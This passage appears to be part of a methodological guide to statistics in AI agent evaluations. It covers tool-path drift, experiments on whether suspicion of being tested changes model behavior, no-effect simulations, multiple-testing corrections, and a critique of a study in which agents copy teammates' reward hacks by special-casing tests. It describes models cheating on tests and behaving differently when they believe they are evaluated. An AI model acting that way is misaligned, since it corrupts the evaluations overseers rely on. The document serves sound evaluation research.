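Similar questions arise when evaluators sort runs by what an agent did. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) claims that agents often fail because they stray from the usual path of tool calls. The data come from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 office and software tasks. Each of 22 models attempted every task three times. For each task, Lee defined the usual tools as those that appear in more than half of the successful runs, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one under study. A run's score is the number of usual tools it used divided by the number of tools that are either usual or used in the run. If the usual tools are A, B and C, and a run uses A, B and D, its score is 2/4.

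Lee then compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. Of the 515 model-task pairs with both outcomes, 488 were usable. Successful runs scored .060 higher on average (95% confidence interval .043 to .077).

This design removes the effect of differences in ability between models and in difficulty between tasks. A rough calculation from the paper's group averages suggests that pooling all successful and failed runs would have given a gap of about .12, so the matching removes around half of it. Using only the pairs with mixed outcomes doesn't create a false gap, because if tool choice were unrelated to success, successful runs would score no higher on average than failed ones within those pairs.

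To interpret the result causally, Lee assumes that the variation between runs is *exogenous*, meaning that the random numbers used to generate a run are unrelated to whether it would succeed. This is reasonable for the random numbers, but it isn't enough to support a causal claim, because the same numbers affect everything the agent does. For example, an early misreading of the instructions could lead the agent both to pick unusual tools and to produce a wrong answer, even if the tools did no harm. Lee accepts that the study can't rule out an unobserved cause like this.

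Lee offers some supporting evidence. Runs that began with a less common first tool succeeded 51.3% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The score gap was also close to zero for the first half of the run, which Lee takes as evidence of gradual drift rather than one early mistake. But a hidden misunderstanding might not affect the choice of tools until later.

The gap appears late, which also suggests a timing problem. It was .012 halfway through, .015 at three quarters and .039 at the end, so more than half of it arose in the last quarter. Agents use many of the usual tools at the end of a task. In Lee's example, the three usual tools fetch data, write a file and declare the task finished. An agent that never gets a result to write will score lower because it is failing, whatever caused the failure.

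Lee also reports that one unusual call raises the chance that the next is unusual by 22.7 percentage points. Streak selection bias can't explain the increase, because it would lower the estimate. A more ordinary explanation is that agents tend to use a tool several times in a row, for example to read ten files. If that tool isn't on the usual list, all ten calls count as unusual, even if none of them pushed the agent off course.

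A statistical model predicts that restarting the lowest-scoring third of runs three quarters of the way through would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. The prediction assumes that restarted runs would choose tools as well as successful runs do, but a plain restart is just another attempt by the same AI model. The average success rate in the mixed pairs is about 49%, so a gain of 4 or 5 points seems more realistic. A monitor also can't know when a live run is three quarters complete.

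Lee proposes a better test that starts by copying the state of a run at the point where it has drifted. One copy would continue unchanged, and the other would receive a hint toward the usual tools or a reset to them. A third copy with an equally long but irrelevant hint would show whether the tools matter or whether any interruption helps.

### Four designs, from weakest to strongest

For the question of whether suspicion of a test changes behavior, the available designs differ greatly in what they can establish.

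| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare runs of the same prompt | Whether the remark and the behavior go together for a given prompt | Whether the remark caused the behavior, followed from it or shared a cause with it |
| Resample from a fixed point | Whether behavior changes when a run continues from just after the remark instead of just before it | Whether the model had already recognized the test |
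| Insert the remark, with a matched control | Whether those words at that point change behavior | Whether the model's own remarks have the same effect |
| Change the scenario at random | Whether a sign of a test changes behavior, with or without a remark | Whether the sign works by raising suspicion or in some other way |

A same-prompt comparison takes little work and can use existing data, so it is a good first check. *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness* describes a way to make it less dependent on rare remarks, by using the model's output probabilities to estimate how likely a remark is. This method needed 10 to 100 times fewer runs than counting remarks did, but it doesn't show what the remarks cause.

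With resampling, the evaluator should keep every continuation, including those in which the model repeats the remark. Zhuang and Aranguri found that Qwen3-32B made the same kind of remark again in 66% of continuations that started just before it. Suppose the remark raises the refusal rate from 40% to 60%. The model then refuses in 60% of the continuations that start after the remark. It refuses in .66 × 60% + .34 × 40%, or 53%, of those that start before it, so the measured difference is 7 points instead of 20.

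Dividing that difference by 0.34, the share of runs in which the remark did not return after the cut, recovers the full 20 points. This assumes that a returning remark has the same effect as the original and that the cut changes nothing else. The division also increases the standard error by a factor of 1/0.34, so the evaluator needs almost nine times as many runs for the same precision. If the remark returns 95% of the time, the evaluator needs 400 times as many, which makes resampling impractical.

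Insertion avoids this problem because the experimenter decides which runs contain the remark. The control sentence should match the remark in length, position and tone, since any interruption may change what a model does next. Using several wordings and positions guards against a result that depends on one particular wording or position. The main weakness is that the inserted words may not fit the reasoning around them, and the model may not treat them as its own conclusion.

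Changing the scenario comes closest to what evaluators need to know, because it can reveal effects of recognition that the model never mentions. The experimenter randomly adds or removes a sign of testing and compares all the runs in each group, regardless of what the model wrote. In a quick experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The test used a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative, but Fable 5.2's drop is too large to dismiss as confounding by prompt.

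Other models have reacted differently. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that telling OpenAI's agents they were being evaluated made no significant difference to their performance. Naming an objective for the evaluation shifted their performance substantially, in one direction when the objective was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect. All six models in the study also did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use, whereas the usual worry is that models behave better when tested. A model that guesses wrongly what a test measures may therefore look less safe than it is.

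An edited scenario can differ from the original in more than one way. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that removing instructions about the model's own thinking from the system prompt eliminated signs of awareness. Those instructions could also affect how carefully the model reasons, so a change in behavior after removing them might not come from lower suspicion. Other explanations would be less likely if the comparison covered several unrelated cues that suggest a test, along with edits of similar size that have nothing to do with testing.

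Developers could run this kind of experiment before a release. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, in which 43% of audit transcripts showed internal signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice. The report gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior. Even a figure this high is compatible with a model that behaves better in tests, one that behaves worse, or one whose changes cancel out.

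## Running the whole analysis on data with no effect

The errors described so far can combine. For example, a time limit may remove some runs, a judge may mislabel others, and an average may give misleading weights to the rest. The combined error is hard to work out by hand, but an evaluator can measure it with a *no-effect simulation*, which involves building artificial data that contain no effect, running the whole analysis on them and examining the results.

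Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky could have found their error by running their analysis on simulated players with no hot hand. The average difference would have been −8 points, not the zero they assumed.

For a claim that success at one step makes success at the next more likely, the procedure is:

```
observed = analyze(real_data)

repeat 10,000 times:
    for each task in the real design:
        draw a success rate for this task
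        for each run of the task:
            simulate steps that do not affect each other
            apply the real stopping rule
    drop runs by the real exclusion rules
    add judge errors at their measured rates
    save analyze(simulated_data)

bias    = average of the saved results
p_value = (1 + number of saved results >= observed) / 10,001
```

The function `analyze` has to include every choice that depended on the results. If the evaluator reported the highest rate among 50 scenarios, `analyze` must also pick the highest of 50 simulated rates.

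The check takes few resources and can stop a bad design early. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes six simulations that the researchers ran before taking any measurements on a model, three of which ruled out a planned design. The check can also catch programming mistakes. In *Causal Structure is Inducible but Functionally Decoupled* (2026), a faulty averaging step produced significant results from data with no effect.

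### Choosing the no-effect model

The result depends on the no-effect model, the rules that generate the artificial data. The memoryless agent described earlier seemed to have a momentum of 37.5 points because the evaluator had pooled easy and hard tasks. If the evaluator gives every simulated task the average success rate of 60%, the simulated gap is about zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points, so the real gap looks like overwhelming evidence of momentum. If the simulated tasks keep their different success rates, the simulated gap is also 37.5 points.

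Simulating each task at its observed success rate can cause the opposite error. Suppose all tasks have a true rate of 60%, and the evaluator has one run of ten steps for each. The observed rates will mostly lie between 30% and 90% by chance. Simulating with these rates produces a false gap of 10 points, which could hide real momentum. The evaluator should subtract the variance expected from chance from the observed variance, then draw the simulated rates from a distribution with the remaining variance. Shuffling the steps within each run avoids the problem because it needs no estimated rates.

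Real data can also serve as no-effect data. *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* reviews a brain-imaging example in which Eklund and colleagues analyzed scans of resting people as if they had been performing a task, so any response to the task was false. Tests based on the height of a peak in activity had acceptable error rates, but tests based on the size of an active region did not when researchers used a low threshold to define the region. Researchers have argued over whether resting scans are valid no-effect data, as *Cluster failure revisited* records.

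An evaluator can randomly split one model's runs into two groups and compare them as if they came from two models. This tests the standard errors well, but it can't reveal a judge that raises more false alarms on long transcripts, because both groups contain the same mix of lengths. Several kinds of no-effect data, one for each alternative explanation, therefore work better. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026) used four kinds in its development simulations, before the researchers looked at the real outcomes, and reports what each check could not have detected.

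### Subtracting the bias or testing against the distribution

The average of the simulated results estimates the bias, and their spread shows how far chance alone can move the result. In the earlier example, two identical models had different flagged rates because the judge raised more false alarms on long transcripts. With 1,000 runs of each model, the simulated gap in flagged rates averages 3.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.2.

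Suppose the gap in the real data is 5 points. Subtracting the bias leaves an estimate of 1.2 points but doesn't show whether chance could explain it. To find that out, the evaluator can compare the 5-point gap with the simulated gaps. About 16% of them are at least that large, so there is little evidence of a difference. Testing the same gap against zero would give a p-value below .001. *Classification errors distort findings in automated speech processing* (2025) recommends this kind of simulation for software that labels children's speech.

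Subtraction also assumes that the bias is the same with or without an effect. In the example, the judge misses some of the extra misbehavior, so a 1.2-point excess in the flagged rate corresponds to a true difference of about 1.4 points. To correct for this, the evaluator can add effects of various sizes to the simulated data and find the size that reproduces the real result.

The shape of the distribution can matter too. Miller and Sanjurjo show that for a player who makes 50 of 100 shots, the distribution of the difference in hit rates has a longer tail on the negative side. A bell curve moved 8 points to the left therefore only approximates it, whereas a permutation test uses the actual shape.

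### Thirty behaviors at once

Even an unbiased test can produce false findings. If an evaluator runs independent tests of 30 behaviors at the 5% level and no effects exist, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − .95³⁰, or 79%. The number of tests rises quickly when evaluators compare every pair of models, because *K* models make *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs (*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, 2026). If 20 models behave identically, testing all 190 pairs at the 5% level would produce 9.5 false differences on average.

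The last column of the table shows the results of applying three common corrections to 30 tests. The six smallest p-values are .0004, .0017, .004, .006, .03 and .04, and the rest are above .05.

| Method | Rule for 30 tests | What it keeps to 5% | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accept p-values below .05 | False alarms in each single test | 6 |
| Bonferroni | Accept p-values up to .05/30 | Chance of any false finding | 1 |
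| Holm | Compare the smallest with .05/30, the next with .05/29 and so on, and stop at the first failure | Chance of any false finding | 2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Find the largest *i* for which the *i*th smallest is at most .05 × *i*/30, and accept the *i* smallest | Average share of findings that are false | 4 |

Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and never yields fewer findings, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni's. Both suit public accusations against a particular model. The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the *false-discovery rate*, the average share of findings that are false, and suits a first screening that leads to further tests. Its guarantee can fail when the tests depend on each other in certain ways.

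All three reduce power. An effect that a single test would detect 80% of the time has a 37% chance of passing the Bonferroni threshold for 30 tests. Restoring 80% power takes about twice as many runs.

In the basketball data, the right correction depends on the question. Miller and Sanjurjo tested 25 players one by one and found a significant hot hand in 5. If there were no hot hand, five or more would be significant less than 1% of the time, so the result is evidence that some players were streaky, but it doesn't show which ones. To identify a particular player, Ritzwoller and Romano needed the smallest of 26 p-values to be below about .002, and only Shooter 109's result was consistently significant after correction. The 1985 team had noticed his result but said that one significant player in 26 was to be expected by chance.

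*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a non-significant result after correction doesn't establish that an effect is zero, so the behavior may still exist. It also warns that adjusting p-values can't change which hypothesis a test evaluates.

### Preregistration and fresh data

These corrections require knowing the number of tests, and an evaluator who has tried many prompts, filters and scoring rules may not know it. *Preregistration* limits these choices by having researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template that covers exact model versions, full prompts, the judge's instructions, the handling of refusals and the number of prompts tried in pilots.

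Vaccaro tested whether an irrelevant number pulls a model's estimates toward it, an effect called anchoring. Combining nine models with different prompts, questions and exclusion rules gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. The results ranged from reverse anchoring to effects much larger than people typically show. Some of this spread probably reflects real differences between models and questions, but a researcher could pick three models that agree and present their agreement as a robust finding.

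Vaccaro defends preregistering experiments that cost a dollar and take 30 seconds, because low cost makes it easier to search for a version that works. Some economists have argued that preregistration is pointless for such experiments. Researchers could also search first and register afterwards, so the template includes a question about pilots. Even honest preregistration doesn't remove bias. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky would still have reached the wrong conclusion if they had preregistered their test.

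Like the test set of scenarios described earlier, a held-back replication set protects against choices that nobody counted, but it reduces the chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose the evaluator searches half the runs at the 5% level and tests three candidates on the other half. The effect with 80% power in a single test has only about a 20% chance of passing both stages, compared with 37% for Bonferroni on all the data. Correction is therefore better when the list of tests is fixed in advance, and a held-back set is better when the evaluator gets the hypotheses from the data.

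*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied automated searches in which AI agents looked for patterns in other models' behavior, such as dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. When the agents decided for themselves what counted as a discovery, roughly 40% to 95% of discoveries were false, depending on the search method. Using half of the queries to test the proposed patterns on fresh data, with a correction that allows for dependent tests, lowered the false-discovery rate to around the 10% target. It also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average.

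### Does cheating spread between agents?

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, where an agent is one session of a model, counted once per round. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail. The rules prohibited writing code for specific test inputs and required agents to report tasks they could not complete. In team conditions, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

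The main results differ in who or what determined which agents saw a cheat.

| Result | What determined exposure |
|---|---|
| 94% cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, 4% otherwise | Apparently teammates' own behavior |
| 44% with a cheating neighbor cheated, 2% of others | One planted cheater, then the neighbors' own behavior |
| Cheating rose from 44% to 96%, 9% to 86% and 17% to 58% in three models | The experimenter |
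| On a new problem, 70% cheated after earlier seeing an accepted cheat, 32% after an empty record | The experimenter |

Regression to the mean doesn't explain the 94% cheating rate after an accepted cheat. It would have raised the rate if Vaid had selected sessions in which the agent happened not to cheat and tested those agents again. But when the abstract describes agents that "rarely cheat when working alone", it is referring to the model's overall cheating rate of 7% in that condition.

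Differences between problems are a more serious concern. Vaid reports that 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Suppose agents always cheat on a third of the problems and never on the others, regardless of the record. Then 33% cheat in the first round. In later rounds, every agent that sees a cheat also cheats, and no other agent does. The cheating rates of these two groups would differ by 100 points without any influence between agents.

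Clustering also makes the sample less informative than its size suggests. The 1,224 observations from live teams come from 408 agents on 17 problems, and teammates shared a record. The clustering greatly widens the uncertainty, though it could hardly produce a 90-point gap by itself.

Planting the records addresses both objections. In one experiment, Vaid showed agents zero, one, two or three accepted cheats, which produced the rises of 52, 77 and 41 points in the table. Because Vaid chose the record, an agent's tendency to cheat could not determine what it saw. The tests also compared conditions within each problem. Each condition had 78 agents, which is consistent with six runs on each of 13 problems. Even if all six runs of a problem had the same outcome, the three increases would be about 3.5, 6 and 2.4 standard errors above zero.

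This is strong evidence that seeing an accepted cheat causes more cheating in these models. The effect is smaller than a comparison of 94% with 7% suggests, because one model cheated in 44% of runs even when the record showed no cheats.

Vaid found cheating by 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor and 2% of the others. Each network had 256 agents, including one planted cheater, and ran for four rounds. After the start, an agent's exposure to cheating depended on what its neighbors chose to do. The networks also differed by design, since honest agents posted warnings in some and stayed silent in others. Suppose that, for such reasons, agents cheat 45% of the time in half of the networks and never in the rest. Suppose also that each agent has six neighbors and that agents don't influence each other. Pooling the networks would then show cheating by 45% of agents with a cheating neighbor and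 about 1% of the others, almost exactly the published result.

A no-effect simulation with the same cheating rate in every network would miss the differences between networks. The 2,292 agents belonged to a small number of networks, so one unusual network could noticeably change the pooled gap. A better simulation would shuffle the agents' complete histories among the positions within each network, leaving the planted cheater in place, and recalculate the gap. This keeps the differences between networks and any tendency of an agent to repeat its own behavior.

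In human social networks, similar people tend to become friends, which can look like influence. This design excludes that problem because the agents were copies of one model and the experimenter set up their connections. The planted cheater also allows a fair first comparison between its immediate neighbors and other agents in the same network. That comparison and the planted records make some spread very likely, but 44% against 2% shouldn't be read as the size of the effect.

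Vaid also reports that 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat in their record. This figure needs a comparison group, because 33% cheated with an empty record in the first round of another experiment. Vaid's experiments that changed only the label are better evidence that rejected cheats still spread. The result for new problems also relies on assigned records. With 84 conversations per condition, the 38-point difference has a 95% interval of about 24 to 52 points if the conversations are independent.

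Vaid fixed the sample sizes in advance and used Holm's correction within each experiment. If no effects existed, the chance of a false finding in at least one of the 17 experiments could still be as high as 58%. This risk matters for the smaller contrasts, but not for differences of 40 points or more. Readers can't yet check the preregistered protocols, which Vaid plans to release with the published article.

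The labels are unlikely to explain the large effects. In nearly all the experiments, model-based readers that were not shown the condition checked every submission the detector flagged and a random 10% of the others.

Whether the findings generalize to other models is less certain, because one model, gpt-5.6-luna, accounts for 80% of the agents, including all those in live teams and large networks. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid's secondary meta-analysis drops comparisons in which no agent cheated in either condition, so it can leave out models that resist the effect. The main pooled analysis used a different statistical model and did not have this rule.

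### Questions to ask of a published finding

1. **What did the evaluators count, and out of what?** Look for the number of cases and the number of runs started, for each model and condition.
2. **What did they leave out?** Look for exclusions by reason, the number of scenarios and prompts tried, and a dated plan that shows which choices came before the results.
3. **Who decided which runs were in each group?** Look for random assignment by the experimenter. If the agents' own behavior sorted the runs, look for comparisons within the same task and prompt.
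4. **What does the analysis report when there is no effect?** Look for a simulation or permutation test that keeps the real differences between tasks.
5. **How often is the judge wrong in each group?** Look for human labels on random samples of both flagged and unflagged transcripts from every model.
6. **How many independent observations are there?** Look for the number of tasks, teams or networks, and for standard errors that allow for clustering.
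7. **How many tests did the evaluators run?** Look for a full list, including the failures, and for corrected p-values.
8. **Does the finding hold in new data?** Look for fresh runs of the unchanged scenario to confirm the rate, and for new scenarios and models to show how far it generalizes.
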